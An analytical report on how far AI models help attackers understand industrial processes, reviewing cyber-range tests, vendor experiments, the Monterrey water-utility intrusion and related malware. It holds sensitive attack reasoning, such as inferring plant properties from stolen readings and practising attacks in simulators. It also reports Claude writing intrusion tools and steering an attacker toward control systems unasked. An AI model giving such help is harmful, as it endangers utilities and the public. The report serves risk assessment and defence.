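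In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might assist with industrial intrusions meant to have real-world effects, according to Parameter's *OpenAI Warns New AI Models Could Enable Zero-Day Exploits and Complex Cyberattacks*. The framework itself has no separate threshold for this risk, perhaps partly because it defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No known cyberattack on an industrial site has come near that level, though one that caused a large toxic release or a long power grid failure might.

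OpenAI describes the risk more broadly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document introduced in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). Its "cyber offense" category covers large, sophisticated attacks on critical systems and includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Lack of process knowledge is plausibly one of those barriers. But the category doesn't specify what evidence would show that a model had increased the risk. OpenAI says the earlier framework remains the foundation of its approach.

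In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised in August to revise that earlier framework, mainly to combine safeguards for training and release. The September announcement about Astra still used the 2025 definitions. Under those definitions, a model that was mediocre at hacking could stay below both cyber thresholds and still be very good at explaining stolen plant documents. That ability could be more useful than hacking skill to an intruder who already has access, or to a hacktivist whose targets still use factory-set passwords.

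## What have tests of AI on industrial systems shown?

Since the summer of 2025, a government institute, a national laboratory and several companies have tested AI models on industrial control systems or simulations of them. The models mostly did what the testers wanted. But most of the tests scored whether a model could reach or operate a controller, which it may be able to do without understanding the physical process the controller runs.

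### Cooling Tower in April and May

In spring 2026 AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on OT. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

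In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck on Cooling Tower's IT sections. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

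In the April failure, the model didn't get far enough for the test to measure its understanding of industrial systems, which is why it helps to grant access before scoring understanding. The May success is also hard to interpret. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts, so it completed the industrial steps at least three times. Its success rate on the industrial part could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if it reached that part in all ten attempts, to 100 per cent, if the IT sections stopped it in the other seven.

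The small number of attempts adds more uncertainty. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 11 to 60 per cent. If the April version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, luck alone would produce a gap as large as zero successes against three about one time in five. The improvement on The Last Ones makes luck a less likely explanation, but it also suggests the model had simply become better at ordinary hacking.

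The steps in Cooling Tower, the industrial range, were harder on average than those in the 32-step range. If every step of a range were equally hard and independent of the others, finishing seven steps 30 per cent of the time would mean succeeding at each one about 84 per cent of the time (0.84⁷ ≈ 0.3). Finishing 32 steps 60 per cent of the time would mean succeeding at each about 98 per cent of the time. The difference may be because industrial systems are unfamiliar to the model, or because AISI divided the work into bigger steps. The average for Cooling Tower also includes the IT steps that had stopped the earlier version.

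A completion rate also does not show whether the model understood a physical process. An agent might complete an industrial step by recognising a protocol and sending a valid command, or by working out how a pump affects a temperature, and it would receive the same score.

AISI also notes that its ranges don't penalize actions that would set off security alerts. An agent can therefore experiment freely, without needing to predict much. The lack of a penalty probably matters more in a plant than in an office, because experiments on the process can give an attacker away.

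### Does Zero Energy contain any industrial equipment?

AISI's hardest range is an office network, although its name suggests a power company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the range simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and experts spent five months building it. Neither description includes a controller, an operator screen or a physical process.

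*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Faisal puts the fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes and its cost at about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the network had no active defenders, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

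For a plant owner, this is evidence about how likely an attacker is to get in. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate of 76 per cent or more on this network. A model could have solved Zero Energy without any engineering knowledge.

Running the Astra models on Cooling Tower would show more clearly how AI handles the industrial steps. The April version of Mythos got stuck on the IT sections, and a model that can get through a hardened office network is less likely to get stuck there.

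### Moving equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory

The test that sounds closest to physical damage came from Booz Allen in October 2026. The firm gave AI models objectives in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective. They found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment.

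Press accounts differ slightly on what the best-known figure, 16 minutes, covers. Townsend writes that the models took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies the same figure to breaching the network and manipulating the equipment together. On Townsend's more specific account, the figure measures access and may not include any time spent working out what the equipment did.

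Valves, pumps and motors are made to move, so moving them does not necessarily cause damage. Opening the valve at the Norwegian dam did no known damage, whereas commands to the generator in the Aurora test wrecked it. A model that moved equipment may therefore have caused anything from a nuisance to a broken machine, depending on what was attached to the controller and what protected it. In PLCBench, agents often changed a value that the process used without maintaining the harmful condition.

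Moving a chosen piece of equipment takes some process comprehension, because the model has to find out which data point controls which device. If Booz Allen's models did this on unfamiliar systems within minutes, part of the mapping problem may be getting much easier. How much the result shows depends on the objectives the models were given. An agent told to start a particular conveyor needs the mapping, but one told to make anything move can try values until something does. Well-labelled operator screens would also have made the mapping much easier.

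A perfect score also can't show where the models' ability ends. If one of the eight scenarios had included a working safety system and an operator who corrected odd readings, a failure there would have been more informative than another success. AISI's result of 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower shows that the range was hard enough to separate good runs from bad ones. The two results are hard to compare because AISI tested five months earlier, and Booz Allen may have used better models, better supporting software or easier objectives.

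Booz Allen sells protection against the kind of attack it tested. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 OT security assessments, over 200 specialists, and laboratories that replicate real industrial equipment and software. Those laboratories make the firm well qualified to run such a test. But it also chose the scenarios, the objectives and which numbers to publicise, and a result of "16 minutes" helps it sell its services.

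### Adapting an attack to another controller

Forescout, a network security company, tested the narrower skill of adapting an existing exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to a different device. Its researchers had written the exploit for one model of PLC made by WAGO, and they wanted to see whether AI could make it work on a similar WAGO model. The flaw was in a networking component that other products also use, but the exploit depended on details specific to the original model.

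Security researchers gave Claude a terminal, a tool for analysing compiled programs, and the physical controller (Paganini, 2026, *$536 and 8 Hours*). Claude had neither the source code nor a debugger. It succeeded after 8 hours and 32 minutes, and the computing cost $535.74 (ITPro, *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*).

Claude needed significant human expertise to get past dead ends and false leads, according to ITPro, and Paganini also describes a lot of guidance from the researchers. The $536 covers only the AI, not the time of people who already knew the flaw and had exploited it once before. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the researchers saw significant hurdles to repeating the attack without human guidance.

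It is also unclear how much time Claude saved, because there was no comparison with the same researchers working unaided. AI made an enormous difference if they would otherwise have needed a month, but it was only a convenience if they would have needed two days. The researchers were also far more skilled than most of the people AI might help, so the result is weak evidence of how much it would help a hacktivist who has never analysed a controller's software.

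The experiment required no understanding of any physical process, because the aim was to run the researchers' own code on a controller. A PLC runs the same way whether it controls a brewery or a sewage pump. The experiment is relevant to the other route to physical damage, in which attackers ruin the control devices themselves, as they did at the Polish wind and solar farms. If AI makes it easier to adapt an attack from one product to another, attackers can reuse their knowledge of devices even more widely.

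Paganini reports that later in Forescout's test, code written by the AI accidentally broke the controller for good. This counts as equipment damage under the definition used for the wind farms. The result would suit an attacker who only wanted to ruin devices, but it is a bad sign for one who wanted a particular effect on a process. Faulty code also caused the Triton attack to fail, and in Forescout's test the code had an unintended effect even though Claude had access to the device and experts were watching.

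### Rebuilding known attacks on a model water plant

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a defensive project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that runs a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant for CISA. The researchers wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders recreate a known attack, or the methods of a known group, to test whether their protections would stop it. After fixing a weakness, defenders can rerun the attack to check the repair.

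In the summer of 2025, PNNL's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 with software they had built to let it turn written instructions into chains of actions on the plant's network. They supplied ready-made tools for some of those actions. PNNL estimates that the system reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour working weeks, that is at least about 27 times as fast.

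PNNL made the estimate itself and did not time a second team working without AI for comparison. The estimate also leaves out the time the researchers spent building the tools, which would matter little to a laboratory that emulates many attacks but a lot to someone who wants to carry out a single attack.

The experiment did not test process comprehension, although the water plant was a model of a physical process as well as of a network. The researchers asked Claude to recreate known attacks, whose designers had already chosen the target and the intended effect, so Claude only had to carry out the steps. Anthropic's example of the model's resourcefulness comes from ordinary hacking. When a supplied tool failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude noticed and switched to another known technique.

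Anthropic sells the model in the test, so it benefits from evidence that Claude helps defenders, although it also says that improving its models could help attackers. PNNL has less to gain commercially. Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models, so whatever ability the test measured has probably improved since.

### A hacking competition with industrial puzzles

In 2025 CAI, an AI system made by Alias Robotics, competed against human teams in a capture-the-flag contest run by Dragos. Entrants in such contests solve puzzles to find hidden pieces of text that prove they have the answer. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished in the top ten. Alias Robotics gives the duration as 24 hours and the cost as €1.44, which presumably covers only running the model.

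The challenges involved industrial protocols, operator screens and PLCs from several manufacturers, and Alias Robotics says they required deep knowledge of the field. Much of the contest was analysing malware, examining recorded network traffic and reverse-engineering programs, which are skills an investigator uses after an attack. These skills overlap with process comprehension when a contestant has to work out what a message makes a device do, but a puzzle with a fixed answer seldom requires predicting how a whole plant will respond. For example, a contestant could find text hidden in a recording of pump commands without knowing what would happen if the pump stopped.

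Both companies have a commercial interest in the contest. Alias Robotics uses the result to promote CAI, and Dragos sells monitoring for the kind of networks that the puzzles imitate. But the contest has one advantage over a vendor's own laboratory test, because Dragos set the problems and Alias Robotics had to solve them under the same rules as everyone else.

Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, another small project, gives four models the job of a security tester on two simulated systems, one of them the controls of a water treatment plant. The models have to find weaknesses while keeping the system available and managing the risk to its operation. In an industrial setting, this could measure understanding of the process quite directly, because a tester has to know which actions would disturb the plant in order to avoid them, and an attacker needs the same knowledge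 to cause damage. Scoring caution would also be safer than scoring destruction. But a model can be cautious by doing very little, so the score for useful findings has to count alongside the one for safe operation.

### How much of this evidence concerns the process?

The table includes PLCBench for comparison. Its last column gives the tester's or promoter's commercial interest.

| Test | What the model had at the start | Result | Grasp of the process needed | Sells security or AI? |
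|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, AISI, April and May 2026 | Access to an undefended network | Not finished in April; 3 of 10 attempts in May | Unclear; the score combines IT and industrial steps | No |
| Zero Energy, AISI, December 2026 | Access to a hardened office network | 12 of 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra | None | No |
| Booz Allen, October 2026 | A compromised machine at the network's edge | Every objective in eight scenarios; equipment moved | Probably some mapping of data points to equipment | Security |
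| Forescout, September 2026 | A working exploit for a similar controller, and expert guidance | Exploit adapted in 8 hours 32 minutes | None | Security |
| PNNL and Anthropic, summer 2025 | Known attacks and ready-made tools | Three hours instead of weeks, by PNNL's estimate | Little, since the attacks already existed | AI (Anthropic) |
| Dragos competition, 2025 | 34 puzzles | 32 solved | Little; mostly protocols, malware and network traffic | Both |
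| PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | A controller's address, a description of the process and a harmful condition | In 62 of 240 runs, changed a relevant value without maintaining the condition | Some mapping and behaviour over time | No |

Of these seven results, only PLCBench's depends on keeping a process in a harmful condition, and its agents could learn how by trial and error. Booz Allen's models probably had to solve part of the mapping problem, and Mythos may have had to do so on Cooling Tower. The other four results are about access, devices or the speed of carrying out a known plan. None of the seven measures the parts of process comprehension that determine whether a disturbance becomes damage, which are explaining a plant's safeguards, combining its drawings with its controller programs, and predicting what operators would notice.

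An invented example shows why successes on such tests should change an assessor's mind so little. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model understands industrial processes. A model that understands them would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would still pass 80 per cent of the time, because passing only requires operating the controls. A pass then raises the probability that the model understands the process from 50 to only 54 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). If a model without understanding would pass just 20 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 83 per cent. Most of the tests in the table are closer to the first case.

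For the same reason, these tests give no reason to think that models lack process comprehension. Apart from PLCBench, they barely tested for it. None of the tests measured uplift.

The published results may also overstate how often AI succeeds, because a security company would have little reason to publicize a test in which its AI agents failed to move any equipment. AISI, by contrast, reported both Mythos's failure on Cooling Tower and its later success. Even if the companies' figures are accurate, they are better evidence that AI can sometimes operate industrial equipment than of how often it would do so at a plant that hadn't been chosen for the test.

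## Do AI models remove the bottleneck?

Tests so far have hardly measured process comprehension, so the dispute over how AI affects it rests mainly on real intrusions and professional experience. Some specialists think AI already supplies the industrial knowledge that attackers used to lack. Others reply that a model may contain general information about how waterworks operate but none about a particular one. Most of the people on both sides sell industrial security, and they draw on very few cases.

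### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. Researchers at Gambit Security discovered the campaign, recovered many of the attacker's files, and asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of those files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish.

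In January the attacker, already inside the utility's office network, had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, a product that passes data between a plant's control systems and its office computers. It recognised that the gateway might lead to the control systems and recommended it as a priority target. The attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT), according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and made two rounds of automated password guesses. They all failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see how the plant was running.

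Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* says: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." But Dragos also says that current models offer no novel capabilities specific to OT. Both can be true, because AI can enable an attacker to do things they couldn't do without it, even if skilled attackers could already do them.

The knowledge Claude provided was narrow, however. Claude identified a kind of product and understood why an attacker might want it. In the five-stage account of an industrial attack, that work belongs to access and perhaps the very beginning of discovery, and it required no understanding of pumps, tanks or water treatment. Because the password held, the case also doesn't show how well Claude would have understood the plant if it had got in.

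Dragos thinks recognizing industrial systems still matters, because far more intruders attack office IT than OT, and a model that points out these systems will lead some of those intruders to target OT. WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing threat information, also says in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI is expanding the pool of adversaries who can target OT.

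This argument concerns the number of attempts more than the chance that one succeeds. Suppose that 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' office networks, and that 20 of them go looking for control systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing damage. Those 20 cause one damaging incident a year on average. Suppose AI then leads a tenth of the other 980 to try as well, and that these 98 newcomers each have only a 0.5 per cent chance. The number of attempts rises almost sixfold, but the expected number of damaging incidents rises by about half, from 1 to 1.49. These figures are invented, but attempts will rise by a much larger proportion than expected incidents whenever the newcomers know much less than the people already trying.

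Nobody knows what the Monterrey attacker would have done without AI. Dragos estimates that Claude cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours, and that finding the gateway, which took a few hours, would have taken considerably longer by hand. Dragos based these estimates on experience, without a comparison group.

Dragos also has interests on both sides. It concludes from the case that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that plants need monitoring, which it sells, so it could gain from making AI look dangerous. But it could also gain from staying on good terms with AI developers. *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), a Dragos advertisement for a webinar, mentions unpublished work with leading AI developers and a test of Dragos's own product under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping selected organisations secure their software. Dragos's report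 that the attempt failed is more reliable than its forecasts, because the report rests on recovered files.

### Experts who think the barrier is falling

In November, Alspach (2026) interviewed specialists for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, an article in the trade publication CRN. They broadly agreed that AI is making industrial systems easier to attack, but their claims differ more than that agreement suggests. All of them work for companies that sell security products or services.

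Samuel Linares, who leads OT security at the consulting firm Accenture, thinks the new models can guide someone who knows nothing about OT into doing very dangerous things. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security argues that obscure equipment used to be fairly safe because few attackers would spend weeks on a system with a dozen copies in the world, but that now it might take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". His figure is rhetorical, and adapting Forescout's exploit to a similar controller took hours, hundreds of dollars and a lot of human expertise. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a former branch chief at CISA, expects AI mainly to increase the volume and pace of ordinary attacks, because much of the attack activity in OT requires nothing novel.

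Harry Thomas, a founder of the OT security company Frenos, makes the claim closest to process comprehension. He says attackers can now get from a model what they might once have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system. Wieczorek's claim is about devices, and McConnell's is about the number of attacks. Linares could be right even if models had no process comprehension at all, because opening valves at random can be dangerous.

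*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, did better than those three at 36.2 per cent. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2 per cent.

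The models had facts about the target, so these scores are some evidence that the best models can combine facts into a plan. The scores don't measure how many of the plans would have worked. A plan that looks complete can still fail because the target information left out a relief valve. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders can't tell why frontier models' scores differed so widely. Some models may have refused, for instance. Thomas says the supporting software was fairly simple and that better software could have raised the scores.

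### Malware by someone who didn't know the plant

The sceptics' best example is ZionSiphon, malware that the security company Darktrace described in April 2026. It was apparently meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, partly by raising the chlorine in the water. Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which both sell industrial monitoring, each published a report on it titled *ZionSiphon*. Dragos dismisses it as a poor attempt to produce OT malware with a language model. Nozomi also sees signs of a language model's work but thinks the program is probably a mock-up or a demonstration that was never meant to work.

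Some of its faults were ordinary programming errors. The others correspond closely to parts of process comprehension:

| Part | What the program got wrong |
|---|---|
| Design of the site | It looked for software and files that appear to be invented |
| Mapping from data points to equipment | It guessed what a number meant from how large it was |
| Safeguards | It took no account of interlocks or of how little a pump can deliver beyond its normal range |
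| What operators would notice | It took no account of water-quality monitoring or of the staff watching it |

The guess about numbers could not have worked reliably at any plant, because manufacturers and sites store the same measurement in different places. Nozomi Networks notes that the author would have needed the plant's own documents, or earlier reconnaissance, to know which value to change. Even with that knowledge, engineers choose dosing pumps to suit the plant's normal flow, so no command can make a pump deliver many times more than that. Dragos estimates that a working version would take months of research into desalination and the particular victim, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

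That is much the same argument Green and colleagues made in 2017, now applied to code from a model. But ZionSiphon is weak evidence about what AI can do at its best. Outsiders don't know which model the author used, what they asked it, or how hard they tried, and if Nozomi Networks is right, they may not have tried at all. A model given a plant's real files would not have needed to invent any. Bad malware is also easier to find and identify than good malware. Dragos says its analysts regularly find OT attack tools in public collections, and that many don't work. A careful group would be less likely to leave its tools there.

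### The warning about AI-written scripts

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting Siemens controllers in the United States and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The most frequent targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. NSA (2026) added in its press release that attackers were also targeting other makers' PLCs.

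The agencies believe AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such working tools, but they do not say by how much or compared with what. The scripts rely on public information about the controllers and on known weaknesses. Plants whose controllers anyone can reach from the internet are most at risk.

The agencies also judge that attackers who can read a controller's data are probably using this access for long-term reconnaissance, to understand each target before they try to change anything. If so, AI is helping them with the controller, but they still learn about the process by watching the plant. They presumably would not spend time on this if they had already learned what they needed from the model. They could also give the data to a model to interpret, though the agencies don't report the attackers doing so.

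The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences but doesn't describe any plant where they had happened. Unlike the companies, the agencies have nothing to sell, but they have good reason to warn early because a false alarm harms them less than a missed attack.

In November the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure operators, government and the security industry. The paper argues that keeping essential services running through an attack should become a central aim of US AI security policy. It makes 18 recommendations on basic security, the use of AI in defence, and coping with disruption.

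The coalition's report usefully records what practitioners want, but it adds little evidence about what AI can do. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, notes that the coalition cites the government's earlier warnings about AI-written scripts. WaterISAC's notice likewise summarises Dragos's work, and the CRN article uses Monterrey as its real-world example. Because these publications draw on earlier material, counting them would suggest there is much more evidence than there is.

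### What a model knows, can work out and has to observe

The question is easier to answer separately for each kind of knowledge. The judgements in the table are based on the cases and tests so far, and assume a strong current model. The third column also assumes that the intruder has stolen the plant's files.

| Part of process comprehension | Does the model already have it? | Could it work it out from stolen files? | What would still be missing? |
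|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering | Mostly | Manuals would fill many gaps | Little |
| Design of the site | Only if the drawings are public | Yes, if they are complete and current | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Mapping from data points to equipment | No | Mostly, from engineers' files | The meaning of unlabelled points |
| Behaviour over time | Only what is typical | Partly, from stored readings | Behaviour far from normal |
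| Safeguards | Only what is typical | Which ones should exist | Whether they work today |
| What operators would notice | Only what is typical | Alarms and written procedures | Habits and attention |

A model with general engineering knowledge saves attackers time but doesn't give them anything hard to get. It probably helps hacktivists most, since they tend to know the least. Claude used this kind of knowledge when it recognized the gateway in Monterrey.

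The third column matters more. Matching data points to equipment is slow work that involves comparing thousands of names and descriptions across several files, and language models are well suited to it. Townsend reported that the models in Booz Allen's laboratory found their way around unfamiliar systems, which probably required a little of this matching. AI may save groups like Volt Typhoon the most time here.

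Process engineers' ordinary tasks would be a good way to check this column. Reading a piping and instrumentation diagram requires knowledge of a site's design, and explaining a controller's program requires the mapping. A hazard and operability study requires knowledge of safeguards, and running a simulated plant requires knowledge of how it behaves over time. PLCBench covers the last of these tasks. Its agents did better with more detailed readings, so a lack of information about the particular process was probably limiting their performance.

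The kind of error matters as well as the score, since omitting a hazard from a study is a different mistake from inventing a valve. An engineer can correct either by checking the drawing or walking to the pipe, but a distant attacker may not discover the error until the attack fails. A plan also usually depends on many facts at once. If it depends on 20 facts about the plant, and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, all 20 will be right only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99 per cent accuracy, the figure is 82 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one would ruin the plan, although a crude attack might work despite some errors. For a precise attack, a fairly small improvement in accuracy could make a large difference, so a model that still makes occasional mistakes on engineering documents might soon become much more useful.

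AI has therefore probably removed most of the difficulty of learning how such plants work in general. It will likely reduce the work of understanding stolen files, though nobody has measured by how much. The barrier remains in the last column, and the two sides mainly disagree about how high it is.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Sceptics often point to tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but have never put into words. An operator may know that a certain valve sticks in cold weather, or that a pump sounds different before it fails. A model can't read knowledge that was never written down, so these sceptics argue that some of process comprehension will always be limited to people at the plant.

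The argument is right about some facts and wrong about others, because unwritten knowledge can still leave traces in the data. Take the invented tank of water from earlier. Suppose an intruder has no drawing of it, but does have stored readings from a few minutes when 0.5 m³ more water entered each minute than left. The readings show the level rising by 5 cm a minute. Since

area = (inflow − outflow) / rate of rise = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 m²

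the intruder now knows the size of the tank. A sticking valve would leave a trace too, as a delay between the command to open it and the change in flow. Operators may never have described the delay to anyone, but software could find it in a year of readings faster than a person could.

The same readings contain nothing about the overflow pipe if the water has never risen that far. They don't show whether someone has blocked the pipe or whether the night shift takes the high-level alarm seriously. In a real case, at the Sayano-Shushenskaya power station, vibration readings might have hinted at a problem, but only an inspection could have shown how much strength the bolts had left.

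The useful distinction is therefore between facts that affect the plant's data in normal operation and facts that don't, rather than between written and unwritten knowledge. Better models will learn more from the data, but they can't learn facts that it doesn't reflect. Many of those facts concern the safety margin, which an attacker who wants to break something most needs to know.

An attacker can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing damage that doesn't depend on the missing facts. For example, someone who only wants to ruin controllers doesn't need to know about the overflow pipe.

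### Does a failed attempt give the attacker away?

A related argument is that attackers get only one chance. An engineer who is wrong about a plant can try again, but an attacker's mistake may shut down the process and prompt an investigation. An AI model helping the attacker would therefore have to be right the first time.

How strong this argument is depends on how often defenders recognise a failure as an attack. Let s be the chance that an attempt works, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the intruder thrown out. If the intruder keeps trying until one or the other happens, and learns nothing along the way, then

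P(eventual success) = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

| Chance that an attempt works | Chance that a failure ends the intrusion | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |

In this invented example, doubling the attacker's skill helps the attacker less than cutting the chance of discovery from 50 to 10 per cent. The chance at real plants may be closer to 10 per cent. At both Petro Rabigh and the Polish heat and power plant, people at first took the attack for an ordinary fault or mistake. The formula also ignores the fact that attackers can learn from a failure.

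AI could affect both numbers. Thomas told Sabin that a model can map a system slowly, without the limits of human patience or time. Paul Shaver, who heads OT security at Armadin, added that AI agents can already explore networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off security alerts. If they are right, AI helps attackers learn more by watching before they have to risk an experiment.

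But patient watching can't reveal how the plant behaves in conditions it never reaches on its own, so an attacker who needs to know that must still experiment and risk discovery. Sabin also notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt could disrupt a service. The disruption would make the attempt more visible, but it would also cause some harm.

### Practising in a simulator

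An attacker could avoid the risk of experimenting on a real plant by letting an AI agent practise on a simulated one. The agent could fail thousands of times without alerting anybody, and faster than any human team could. The makers of Stuxnet apparently needed rare machines and uranium gas to test their attack, so replacing even part of such a test site with software would save a great deal of money and effort.

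If the simulator is inaccurate, the agent can learn attacks that fail on the real process. Suppose it practises on a simulation of the tank that leaves out the level controller. In the simulation, opening the inlet further reliably causes an outage by tripping the process after 20 minutes. On the real tank, the level controller keeps the same command from even setting off the alarm. More practice would not reveal the mistake, because every simulated run would leave out the controller.

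Heavy practice can make simulator errors a bigger problem. An agent that tries a thousand plans and keeps the best one will tend to keep a plan that benefits from those errors. Engineers who design equipment by computer have the same problem, and they deal with it by physically testing the result, which is what the attacker was trying to avoid.

An attacker has to know the plant already to build an accurate simulator, so simulation speeds up the use of process knowledge more than it replaces that knowledge. The exception is a simulator built by the owner, since some operators train staff on detailed models of their own plant. An intruder who stole one would get much of the plant's design and its behaviour over time in a form that an agent could use immediately. Owners should probably protect these models at least as carefully as their drawings. The models may still not cover conditions that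 would destroy equipment, because staff train to avoid those conditions.

### Where safeguards are weakest

McConnell argues that AI will mostly increase run-of-the-mill attacks. If so, the bottleneck may not matter much at the most exposed sites. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes an earlier OT Cyber Coalition paper that cited recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices involved should never have been on the internet and had default passwords or none. An attacker needs little process comprehension, or help from AI, to cause a nuisance at such sites.

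Process comprehension was not much of a bottleneck at such sites, so it is misleading to say that AI removes it. AI could still increase the number of attacks, and it could make some nuisance attacks more harmful by explaining to the attacker what the device controls.

AI could add more harm through extra attacks on weak sites, such as small waterworks, or through better attacks on well-protected plants, such as refineries, depending on how bad each kind of incident is. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on weak sites, with a 1 per cent chance of damage each, and 10 on well-protected plants, with a 0.1 per cent chance each. If AI doubles the attempts on weak sites, it adds 10 damaging incidents a year. If it makes each attempt on a well-protected plant five times as likely to succeed, it adds only 0.04. But if an incident at a well-protected plant does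 1,000 times as much harm, that 0.04 is equivalent to 40 incidents at weak sites. An assessor who only counts incidents could therefore underestimate the risk to well-protected plants.

The two risks also need different evidence. If AI is increasing crude attacks on exposed devices, attack statistics will show it fairly soon. Rare attacks on well-protected plants leave almost no statistics to study until one happens, so an assessor has to rely on tests of process comprehension.

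### Do defenders gain more?

Defenders can use the same models, and they start with far better information. A plant's owner has all the drawings, stored readings and programs, and can ask an operator about the valve that sticks. Engineers can inspect the overflow pipe. Defenders don't have to hide their work, and they can check a model's mistakes against the plant itself. They can find out everything in the last column of the table of knowledge more easily than an attacker can.

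SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) describes EmberAI, which lets analysts ask about a plant's devices, weaknesses and network activity in ordinary language, and ranks threats by their effect on operations. Dragos presents it partly as an answer to the shortage of OT security specialists. Wieczorek told Alspach that AI could make it practical to build protection for a system with only a dozen copies in the world, a market that used to be too small. This is the defensive counterpart of Wieczorek's argument about attackers, and it is equally plausible.

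However, defenders often have to wait for a planned shutdown to repair a weakness they have found. Suppose an attacker and a defender start studying a plant on the same day and both need 60 days to find the same weakness. The attacker can use it a day later, but the defender has to wait 180 days for the next planned shutdown. The plant is exposed from day 61 to day 240, or 179 days. If AI cuts the study to 5 days for both of them, the plant is exposed from day 6 to day 185, which is still 179 days.

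In this example, if both sides speed up equally, the period of danger starts sooner but lasts just as long. A quicker repair or an earlier start by the defender would shorten it. A defender who began 180 days before the attacker would finish in time in either case. Owners can start whenever they like because they already have the records, which an attacker must first steal, but this advantage helps only if they use it.

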